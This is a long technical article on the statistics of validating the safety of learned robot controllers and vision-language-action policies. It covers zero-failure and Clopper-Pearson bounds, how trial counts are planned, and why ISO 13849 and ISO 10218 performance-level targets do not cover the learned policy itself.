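# Sample sizes needed for reliable safety validation of learned robot controllers

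## Learned robot controllers and what a safety claim says

Safety validation means collecting evidence that a machine will rarely cause harm in the conditions where people use it. For a long time, engineers wrote robot controllers line by line. Increasingly, a controller is a function that a computer has fitted to data, and the evidence for its safety tends to be ten to fifty runs on a physical robot or a few hundred in a simulator. Whether that many runs can support a safety claim is a statistical question, and answering it requires a precise statement of the claim.

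### Programs, policies and vision-language-action models

In a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) describe the loop in which a robot works. Cameras and joint sensors measure the scene and the robot's own body. A function, which roboticists call a policy, uses those measurements to pick an action, and a low-level controller turns the action into motor commands. The next measurements register the effect.

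In a conventional factory cell, an engineer writes that function as a program with instructions such as "go to this point", "close the gripper" and "stop if the door opens". A learned policy is a neural network and contains no such instructions. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its output resembles example data, most often recordings of people steering the robot remotely.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers train that model further to output robot actions from camera images and a verbal instruction. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, count RT-2 as the first VLA and find that most recent ones have three to seven billion weights. Policies for handling objects now usually output a short sequence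 of future actions at once. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested policies that ran at ten steps a second and executed eight steps before planning again. The arm therefore followed each plan for 0.8 seconds without using newer images.

An engineer can, at least in principle, find out what a programmed arm does when a hand enters its path by tracing the program to the line that applies. In a learned policy, every weight can be inspected, but no single weight corresponds to "hand in the way". *ROVER* (2025), a method for checking robot policies against rules, assumes that testers can often see only the policy's inputs and outputs. Mathematical analysis of the network can give firm guarantees in some cases, but *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification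 for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that whether it applies depends on the network's architecture and on how complicated a range of situations it must cover.

People find out what a policy does in new conditions by trying it there, and its success rate can fall sharply. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two well-known VLAs succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks, but 0% of the time after the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy on real hardware that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy succeeded in 0 of 8 runs from the same arrangements.

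Some recent controllers combine features of a program and a learned policy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, control robot arms by writing and running code. An inspector can read that code, but a learned model generates it and may write something different for the next task.

### What happens in a trial

A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one run of a policy on a task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. On hardware, a person has to reset the scene, start the run, watch it, and label the outcome.

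The TRI LBM Team took more care over this than most. The operator moved objects until the live camera picture matched an overlaid image of the desired starting scene. The policies being compared then ran from that arrangement in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The operator decided when each run was over and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other staff later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the recorded success in 2.31% of cases and with 6.25% of the individual answers. Errors of that size hardly matter for a success rate near 50%, but they could outnumber the real failures if a safety failure occurs only once in a hundred trials.

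In a simulator, software does all of this. *BiDex-100* (2026), a set of simulated two-handed tasks, computes each object's position from a random seed, so anyone can reproduce the trial. A run ends when the robot succeeds, runs out of time or, in some scenes, grasps the wrong object. The simulator holds the exact state of every object, so nobody has to label anything. Simulated runs take less effort, so samples can be larger. The TRI LBM Team planned 200 simulated runs for each task, policy and condition, compared with 50 on hardware. Simulated results cannot guarantee that a physical robot would have behaved the same way.

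Hardware trials are slow mainly because of the human work between runs. *X2Real* (2026) lists access to a robot, scene setup, reset, safety monitoring and judging the outcome. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which ran many cheap arms in parallel, identifies scene reset as the main manual step. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) completed 14.8 trials an hour with one operator per robot, and each hundred trials took four hours of active human time. At that rate, a thousand trials occupy a robot for about 68 hours and a person for 40. Failed trials can add more work by damaging an object or leaving the robot stuck.

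Sandhu and colleagues sped up testing by automating it and eliminating resets between trials. One vision-language model generates each new task from the scene left by the previous run, and another grades the video. This raised the pace to 23.0 trials an hour and cut human time to five minutes per hundred trials. The automatic grader matched human answers on 90.7% of its yes-or-no questions, but its errors tended to give the robot undeserved credit, which would be a problem if the method were used to assess safety.

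Most published tests remain small. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that fewer than 50 trials is common. In research on robot hands, reported results are most often based on ten trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The same survey mentions a much larger evaluation of a general-purpose policy, which took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of labour at three institutions.

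### A successful trial can be an unsafe one

Suppose a household robot is told to bring a cup from the counter to the table. On the way, its forearm hits a person's hand, but it still delivers the cup. The trial is a task success because the cup is on the table, but it also includes a safety failure, meaning a harmful or prohibited event during the trial. If the arm had frozen over the counter instead, the robot would have failed the task without hurting anyone.

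Task success and safety are therefore separate measurements, and each trial needs both. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts trials into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. Most robot benchmarks have recorded only whether the task succeeded.

The gap between task success and safety is large where researchers have measured it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies with success rates above 90% on tabletop work still broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of their runs. Some of those violations are mild, since pushing an object not involved in the task by more than 5 millimetres counts. The paper also reports 40 trials on a cheap physical arm. Of the 26 successes, 4 were unsafe because the object slipped or fell from the gripper too early, though it still landed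 in the box.

A clean safety record can mislead too. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy may show few violations because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. For example, one pancake-flipping policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues had no collisions in 23 trials, compared with 2 in 17 for another policy. But the first policy picked the pancake up for serving in only 5 of its 23 trials, so its record contains very little evidence about carrying a pancake to a plate.

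### The five parts of a safety claim

"No collisions in 20 trials" describes a past result. People tend to read it as a prediction, but it lacks several things a prediction needs. A policy that collides in 5% of trials has about a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a collision. A complete claim has five parts, shown here for an invented test in which an arm moves a cup to a tray.

| Part | What it settles | In the cup test |
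|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a safety failure | The arm touches anything but the cup, or the cup touches anything but the gripper, table and tray |
| Unit of exposure | What the failure rate is "per" | One trial, lasting one minute |
| Operating conditions | Where the claim applies | One bench, one type of cup, random starting positions inside a marked area, ceiling light, nobody within reach |
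| Bound | How high the failure rate could be | 14% |
| Confidence level | How reliable the method behind the bound is | 95% |

The full claim is that when this policy moves a cup to the tray on this bench, from a random position inside the marked area, under ceiling light and with nobody within reach, the probability of a collision is at most 14% per trial, with 95% confidence. The 14% comes from a standard formula for trials without a failure. The claim is worth writing out in full because many readers will find 14% uncomfortably high for a record with no collisions.

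The event needs a definition that two observers would apply the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. The threshold matters as much as the wording. Luo and colleagues register a contact once its force exceeds 0.1 newtons for several frames, while Fan and colleagues set a force limit of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms. A push of 50 newtons against a vase would count as a contact under Luo's threshold but fall within Fan's limit.

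A collision rate can seem more or less serious depending on the unit of exposure. Fourteen per cent per one-minute trial amounts to eight or nine collisions an hour if the robot works without a break. Someone who shares a room with the robot all day cares about the hourly rate, but laboratories count trials. To convert a per-trial rate to an hourly one, a tester has to know how long trials last and how often the robot performs the task.

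Testers most easily leave the operating conditions out of a safety claim, and those conditions can make the claim mean much less than it appears to. In the robot-hand hardware trials of *SiMDex* (2026), nobody entered the workspace while the robot ran, and trained staff outside it could halt the robot at any time. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that no number of such trials can bound the rate at which the robot would strike a person beside it. An operator's halt may also cut a trial short just before a collision, so testers have to state beforehand in the test plan whether a halt counts as a safety failure.

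The bound is an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is the true probability of a safety failure per trial under the stated conditions. The confidence level describes the method that produced the bound. If a very large number of laboratories each ran twenty fresh trials of the same policy and computed a 95% bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. The rest would be too low by chance, and no laboratory could tell from its own data whether its bound was one of them. The 95% is therefore not the share of trials that are safe or the probability that this particular policy is safe. It also accounts only for chance variation between samples, not for mislabelled trials or a kitchen that looks nothing like the test bench.

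### When trials are not independent

The calculation behind the bound assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Vincent and colleagues explain this as meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't influence another and that the conditions producing the outcomes don't change between trials. Repeated throws of one die satisfy this assumption. Simulated trials come close when the software randomly draws a new starting state for each one. On a physical robot, the assumption fails for ordinary reasons.

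Light is the simplest case. A policy that works from camera images may behave differently at noon and at dusk, and Vincent and colleagues give a sunset during testing as an example of a broken assumption. Twenty trials run from early afternoon into evening mix several failure rates, in proportions nobody chose. Shuffling the order of the policies, as the TRI LBM Team did, exposes them more evenly to the changing light. This protects a comparison between policies but does not measure the failure rate at night.

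Shared setups are harder to notice because the number of trials looks adequate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran each of two shirt-folding policies 25 times, five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so repeating a trial from the same arrangement added little information. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 trials on 28 layouts, with three runs per policy on each layout, or 84 trials per policy. If the three runs on a layout always ended the same way, the effective sample size (the number of independent trials that would give the same precision) would be 28. Testing without resets links trials in a different way, because a cup that falls over in one trial is still lying there in the next.

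Teams can also bias a safety test, even in good faith, by stopping when the results look good. Suppose the robot hits the tray in the fourth trial, and the team blames a careless reset and restarts the count from zero. With enough restarts, any policy that sometimes avoids a collision will eventually produce twenty clean trials in a row, so the 14% bound computed from them is worthless. Stopping after twenty clean trials when fifty were planned is a milder form of the same error. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. A team that wants the option to stop early needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data.

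## How many trials a failure-rate bound needs

The 14% upper bound on the cup-moving arm's collision rate was calculated from 20 trials without a collision. A tester can reverse that calculation to find how many trials are needed for a bound of 5%, 1% or 0.1%.

### Trials without a failure

Let p be the true failure rate, and assume the trials are i.i.d. One trial passes without a safety failure with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. If the arm collided in 30% of its trials, 20 clean trials in a row would occur about eight times in ten thousand, so a tester who sees 20 clean trials can fairly safely rule out a 30% failure rate. The tester cannot rule out 5%, because an arm with that failure rate would have the 36% chance of a clean record mentioned earlier.

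To get a bound, the tester fixes a small probability, α, and rules out every failure rate that would produce a clean record less often than that. The bound is the failure rate at which a clean record has exactly this probability:

(1 − p)^n = α, which rearranges to p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so the bound after 20 clean trials is 13.9%.

When the failure rate p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Medical researchers, who often interpret drug trials with no serious side effects, call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, recommends it for samples larger than 30. In smaller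 samples it errs on the cautious side by overstating the bound (30% instead of 26% after ten trials). The 3 applies only to 95% confidence and becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. An exact formula works at any confidence level, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers one to researchers planning early studies of new treatments.

Solving for the number of trials instead gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p). Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues used this formula in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (2024) to plan acceptance tests for software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills, where the serious error is mistaking a child for an adult. For 95% confidence in error rates below 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, they needed 60, 600 and 1,500 test subjects, rounded up from 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3. The same arithmetic applies to robot trials. The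 last column below uses the 14.8 trials an hour that Sandhu and colleagues managed with one operator per robot.

| Trials, all without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.7 hours |
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.4 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 4 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.8 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 20 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 202 hours |

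Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. Fifty hardware trials, a large test for this field, cannot support a bound below 5.8%, and 200 simulated trials cannot support one below 1.5%. Safety standards use limits per hour of operation, and the rule of three works for these with hours in place of trials.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, emphasise that these failure-rate bounds depend only on the number of trials and the error rate the user chooses, however complex the system is. A policy with seven billion weights therefore needs no more trials than a simple one. Careful engineering cannot reduce the number of trials needed either, unless the tester uses Bayesian methods, which incorporate earlier evidence.

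The table gives one-sided bounds because a tester worried about harm only needs to know how high the failure rate could be. Many papers instead report two-sided intervals, in which half of the 5% allowance for error covers the possibility that the true rate lies below the interval. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a two-sided lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%, compared with 13.9% by the one-sided method. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which has language models set up the training of robot policies, uses an approximate two-sided method, the Wilson interval, for sets of ten runs. For ten successes in ten runs, this method gives an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate, compared with 26% in the table. Readers could mistake these small gaps between methods for differences between robots.

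The bound also assumes that every failure was noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The bound on all failures is the bound on noticed failures divided by the fraction that are noticed. If the person labelling the trials catches only 80% of collisions, 59 trials with no recorded collisions bound the rate of noticed collisions at 5% and the rate of all collisions at about 6.2%.

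The trials must also sample the operating conditions that the claim covers, in the proportions in which those conditions occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes estimating a failure probability from falsification, in which testers deliberately look for a disturbance that makes the system fail. A team that finds no collision in 299 trials designed to cause one may have better reason for confidence than a team that finds none in 299 ordinary trials. But the first team cannot use its trials in the formula, because the formula assumes that trials are drawn at random.

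### When failures occur

If the arm hits the tray once in 20 trials, the textbook margin of error, about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, works badly. With no failures, it gives 0% plus or minus 0%. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) consider it unsafe for any rate close to 0% or 100%. Their acceptance test, designed for buyers who receive a controller without seeing its code, uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

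The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the reasoning for clean records. After k failures in n trials, it is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = α.

Each term is the probability of exactly j failures, and C(n, j) counts the ways to arrange those failures among the n trials. When k = 0, the left side reduces to (1 − p)^n, which gives the zero-failure equation. For one collision in 20 trials, the bound is 21.6%, up from 14% with no collisions.

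Vincent, Feldman and Schwager note that nobody can improve on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound without adding randomness to the calculation. Several popular alternatives, including the Wilson interval, do not guarantee their stated confidence level. If a tester accepts a policy only when a guaranteed 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit, the chance of accepting a policy whose true failure rate exceeds the limit is at most 5%.

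The next table shows how many trials a tester needs in total, depending on how many of them end in a failure.

| Failures in the test | 5% limit, 95% confidence | 5% limit, 90% confidence | 1% limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 132 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 184 | 1,049 |

The 90% column matches the numbers that GS and colleagues publish. Their counts are lower than those in the 95% column only because they accept twice the risk of a wrong certificate. At 95% confidence, their 45 trials give a bound of 6.4%, not 5%.

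In a test for a 5% limit, each failure adds about 30 trials to the required sample at first. The increase falls towards 20 as failures accumulate, because a policy exactly at the limit fails once in 20 trials on average. The table by GS and colleagues goes up to 100 failures, which require 2,275 trials. In a test of that size, the observed failure rate can be as high as 4.4%, compared with 2.3% in a test with three failures. Large samples therefore mostly help policies that are only slightly better than the limit.

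In a simulation by GS and colleagues, a policy that steered a car towards a goal failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, so it missed the 5% limit. The bound was this high because they tested each policy under nine levels of noise and, to correct for multiple tests, divided their 10% allowance for error among the nine. In a single planned test, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. They also counted a run as a failure if the car didn't complete the task. Safety violations alone occurred in 3.0% of runs, with an upper bound of 3.4%.

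The correction matters whenever a team tests several policies and certifies the best, as Vincent, Feldman and Schwager point out. Suppose five candidate policies each collide in 5% of trials and each gets 59 trials. There is a 22% chance that at least one finishes without a collision. To bring that chance back to 5%, the team can limit each policy's chance of a clean record to 1%, which raises the requirement from 59 clean trials per policy to 90.

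GS and colleagues also suggest saving effort by starting with a small test and adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. Doing this with these fixed-size bounds undermines the guarantee. Suppose a team accepts its policy if it has no failures after 59 trials, one after 93, two after 124, or three after 153. Each check is valid alone, but a policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes at least one of them almost 11% of the time, more than double the error rate the team thinks it has. The team must choose one row of the table before the first trial or use a sequential test.

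### The chance that a good controller fails the test

A test can also wrongly reject a controller that meets the limit. If the limit is 1% and a controller fails in 0.5% of trials, its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is 0.995^299, or 22%. The test therefore rejects this controller about 78% of the time.

A zero-failure test needs the fewest trials to certify a given limit, but it is also the most likely to reject a controller that meets the limit. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller needs a true failure rate of about one twenty-eighth of the limit, or roughly one failure in 2,800 trials for a 1% limit. Tests that allow some failures reject fewer acceptable controllers but need more trials. The three designs below all certify a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

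| True failure rate | Passes 299 trials with no failures | Passes 773 trials with up to 3 | Passes 1,945 trials with up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% | over 99% |

At 14.8 trials an hour, the three designs take about 20, 52 and 131 hours of robot time. The choice depends on the failure rate the developers expect. If they expect one failure in several thousand trials, the short test is probably enough. If they expect a rate just under the limit, they should plan the long test or improve the policy first. A failure in a 299-trial test is weak evidence that the controller is bad, since a policy with a failure rate a tenth of the limit still fails the test about a quarter of the time.

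Medical researchers face the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate of such problems below 2.4 per thousand. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group of this kind anyway, so they were very unlikely to see none, and they added comparison groups. A robotics team whose policy has already knocked the tray a few times during development should likewise plan for failures from the start.

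Ivrissimtzis and colleagues still defend the zero-failure rule. They argue that if a test tolerates a few errors, nobody can tell whether the tolerance is for the system or for bad samples in the test set. They consider a strict rule more transparent where testing is cheap and easy to repeat. Their argument is reasonable for a collection of photographs but transfers poorly to a physical robot, because hardware trials are expensive and repeating the test until the policy passes weakens it unless every attempt counts. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of trials has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test in a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

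### Confidence and tightness

A method that always reported a failure rate of "at most 100%" would be perfectly reliable but useless. Vincent and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on policies that imitate human demonstrations, therefore add a second requirement, tightness, which describes how close the bound tends to be to the true rate.

The method computes a lower bound on the success rate and measures its tightness by how far it falls below the true rate on average over repeated tests. That average depends on the unknown true rate, so the method uses the worst case over all possible rates, called the maximum expected shortage. Given any two of confidence, tightness and number of trials, the method determines the third. A team can therefore plan the number of trials around the confidence and tightness it needs, instead of running as many as time allows.

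*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* takes a similar approach to reports of task success. Even in the worst case, about 100 hardware trials per task and condition are enough to give an interval of plus or minus ten percentage points. The survey also found 19 papers with real-robot experiments that never state the number of trials, so no interval can be calculated for their success rates.

Vincent and colleagues also tighten the bound. Successes come in whole numbers, so the Clopper-Pearson method cannot give exactly 95% confidence and gives more instead. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before solving for the bound, a technique long known to statisticians but rarely used. This fills the gaps between whole numbers, making the confidence exactly 95%. No other lower bound with that confidence underestimates the success rate by less on average. The gain is largest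 in small samples.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks, changing the colours of objects or backgrounds so that the policies faced conditions outside their training. For each task, they computed 100 bounds from 40 runs each and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 runs. The bounds held in 90–97% of cases, roughly the spread expected from 100 repetitions of a 95% method.

One hardware test used a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 with extra objects of other colours. The lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, with a maximum expected shortage of 11.8 percentage points. A user who needs 60% success could therefore accept the policy only for tables without other red objects. That is a useful result for a task like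 pouring ice, but if the failures were collisions, even the better bound would allow a collision rate of up to 36%.

Gao and colleagues observe that the 64.1% depends on the random draw. The same 38 successes could have produced anything from about 64% to 66%. The effect is much larger when there are no failures. If U is the random number, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials becomes 1 − (α/(1 − U))^(1/n). After 20 clean trials, a draw of 0.5 lowers the bound from 13.9% to 10.9%, and any draw above 0.95 lowers it to zero. One in twenty clean 20-trial tests would therefore end with a certificate that the robot never collides. The 95% guarantee still holds over many tests, but such a certificate would be hard to defend to the person standing next to the robot. Testers would also be tempted to draw again. For safety claims, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound seems the better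 choice, even though it is slightly looser.

### Bounds on a whole distribution of outcomes

The bounds so far count each trial only as a pass or a failure. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, a trial that peaks at 199 counts the same as one in which the robot touches nothing. If testers record the peak force in every trial, they can use a method from Vincent and colleagues that bounds the entire distribution of such a measurement. For peak force, the method gives upper bounds that hold simultaneously on the share of trials above 50 newtons, above 100, and above every other level.

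A simple version adds the same margin to the observed share of trials above every level. For n trials and confidence 1 − α, the margin is √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). Vincent and colleagues use a slightly smaller one. With 50 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is about 17 percentage points, so if none of the 50 trials exceeded 100 newtons, the tester can say that at most 17% of trials would. If the tester had set the 100-newton limit before the first trial and only counted violations, the bound would be 5.8%.

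The difference grows as the target gets stricter, because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the zero-failure bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A margin of one percentage point takes nearly 15,000 trials, whereas a 1% bound from counting failures takes 299 trials with no failures. In return for the extra trials, the tester can choose the force level after seeing the data and can check whether a good average hides a long tail of bad runs.

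Bounds on an average can be even looser. GS and colleagues report a simulated policy that earned an average reward of about 26 over 10,000 runs, while the guaranteed average was −274. The inequality they used has to allow for the full range of possible rewards, even if the extremes are rare.

Graded measurements are more helpful for ranking policies than for bounding failure rates. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that a sequential method that can use partial credit needed up to 70% less testing than standard fixed-size comparisons to decide which of two policies performs better. A tester who wants to estimate how often a robot will hurt someone from trials in which it only came close must also assume how near misses relate to injuries, and would have to test that assumption too.

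## Failure rates that robot safety rules set as targets

Machinery standards limit the rate of dangerous failures, often to less than one in a million hours. These limits apply only to the machine's protective parts. They do not cover a learned policy that moves the rest of the machine, and they are not limits on how often a robot may hurt someone.

### PFHd and the five performance levels

A robot in a factory cell has protections that work regardless of what its main controller does. For example, if someone opens the gate, a switch signals a separate safety controller, which cuts power to the motors. Engineers call this a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

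ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), grades safety functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHd). A failure is dangerous if it leaves people unprotected, for instance if the motors keep running when the gate opens. A faulty switch that stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count. The 2023 edition shortens the abbreviation to PFH and calls the quantity an average frequency, but only the wording has changed, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association.

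The scale has five performance levels. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, gives level a, the lowest, a dangerous failure rate between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per hour of operation. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* puts the rate for level e, the highest, below one in ten million.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
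| a | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 | 333,000 hours |
| d | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 million hours |
| e | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10 million hours |

Designers calculate a safety function's dangerous failure rate, rather than running a part such as a gate switch for ten million hours to show that it belongs in level e. They split the function into a sensor, a logic unit and an output that cuts the power, and estimate, usually from manufacturers' data, how long each part will run before it fails dangerously. They then allow for any second channel that can still stop the robot when the first one fails, and for the share of faults that built-in checks catch. For this step, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) provides Markov models, which treat the system as moving at known rates between working,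 partly failed and failed states. Finally, the designers add the parts' failure rates. If the gate switch contributes 1 × 10^-7, the logic 0.5 × 10^-7 and the power contactors 3 × 10^-7, the whole function has 4.5 × 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, which is level d.

This works because relays and switches are simple, sell in large numbers and wear out in known ways. The calculation covers random hardware failures, whereas a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. ISO 13849-1 addresses such errors by prescribing how developers specify, review and test safety software at each stage. DGUV notes that the software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A neural network that detects people could therefore run on level d hardware without anyone knowing how often the network misses someone.

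### What ISO 10218 requires of industrial robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the complete application or cell. ISO published a new edition of both in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the previous edition required level d and a particular two-channel design for safety-related control functions across the board. The new edition mostly gives each safety function its own default level:

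| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous motion when someone presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Ends hazardous motion when a guard or sensor triggers it | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres a second | d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the three because it is a backup, and the Machinery Regulation forbids manufacturers to use it as a substitute for other safeguards. People rely on the protective stop, by contrast, every time they walk into the cell.

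Designers can depart from a default level if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard now have their own class and usually need only level b. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controls, describes a draft of the revision that would have let manufacturers drop the two-channel design if they could show a PFHd below 4.43 × 10^-7.

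For robots that work beside people without a fence, IBF Solutions describes limits on the force and pressure of contact. The limits distinguish between clamping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside. They restrict how hard the robot may touch someone, but not how often, and a laboratory can check them with a force gauge in a modest number of measurements.

### Why the targets do not cover the policy

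Suppose the cup-moving arm stands in a cell with a light curtain across the opening, and its policy hits the tray in one trial out of 20. These collisions are not dangerous failures of the protective stop, which fails dangerously only if somebody breaks the light beam and the arm keeps moving. The robot can therefore have a level d protective stop even though its policy has a 5% collision rate.

This arrangement is reasonable for people outside the cell. Suppose workers reach through the light curtain ten times an hour and the stop has a PFHd of 10^-7. If the stop fails, someone will reach in within minutes, so the rate at which a worker first encounters a moving arm is about 10^-7 per hour. The quality of the policy hardly affects that rate. The designer only has to ensure that the arm always halts before a hand can reach it, however the policy was moving it. This is why the safety of industrial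 robots has never depended on trials of the main program.

This arrangement fails when stopping the robot doesn't remove the danger. A household robot carrying a pan of hot soup past a child can spill it while every safety function works, and a sudden stop might cause the spill. A robot that hands someone a knife blade first doesn't exceed a contact force limit until the person is already hurt. In such cases the policy itself has to behave safely, and a PFHd calculated for the robot's stop circuit doesn't measure whether it does.

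A developer could also use a learned component for a safety function, for example by replacing the light curtain with a camera and a network that recognises people. The hourly target would then apply to the network, whose PFHd is difficult to estimate.

### The hours needed to show a rate by testing

To show through testing alone that it meets one of these limits, a learned component would have to run for about 3/λ hours without a failure, where λ is the limit in failures per hour. This estimate comes from the rule of three and assumes a constant failure rate.

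For the upper limit of level d, λ is 10^-6, so the test takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for a single robot running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish in 125 days if all of them ran the same policy under the conditions that the claim covers. If the robots worked only one eight-hour shift each weekday, the test would take 1,440 robot-years. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. Level e takes ten times as long as level d, or about 3,400 robot-years of continuous operation without a failure.

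Ordinary hardware studies are nowhere near this scale. The table assumes trials of one minute and no safety failures.

| Evidence without a failure | Hours of operation | Upper bound per hour (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials | 0.33 | 9 |
| 50 trials | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| 2,700 trials | 45 | 0.07 |
| One robot for a year | 8,760 | 0.0003 |
| 342 robots for a year | 3 million | 0.000001 |

The bound from 50 clean trials is 3.6 million times the limit for level d. The third row has about as many trials as the whole evaluation by the TRI LBM Team, one of the largest in the field, and its bound still allows a failure every 15 hours. Only operating time counts. At the 14.8 trials an hour that Sandhu and colleagues achieved with one operator, a robot doing one-minute tasks operates for about a quarter of the time. At that rate, 3 million hours of operation would take a single test bench nearly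 1,400 years.

The level d limit applies to each safety function separately. A robot with 20 safety functions, each at the upper limit, could have up to 2 × 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour in total, or one in almost six years. One could reasonably argue for using this looser figure as a single limit for the whole robot. Showing that the robot meets it would still take about 150,000 hours of testing without a failure, or 17 robot-years.

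Testing is also harder because a failure in a safety function shows up only when something triggers the function. If nobody approaches the robot during 3 million hours, the test provides no evidence that the robot would have stopped for a person. People have to approach the robot during the test about as often as they will in real use, and in as many different ways. A test in which everybody stands upright won't reveal that a person detector misses someone crouching in a dark coat.

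### Standards for service robots and robots that balance

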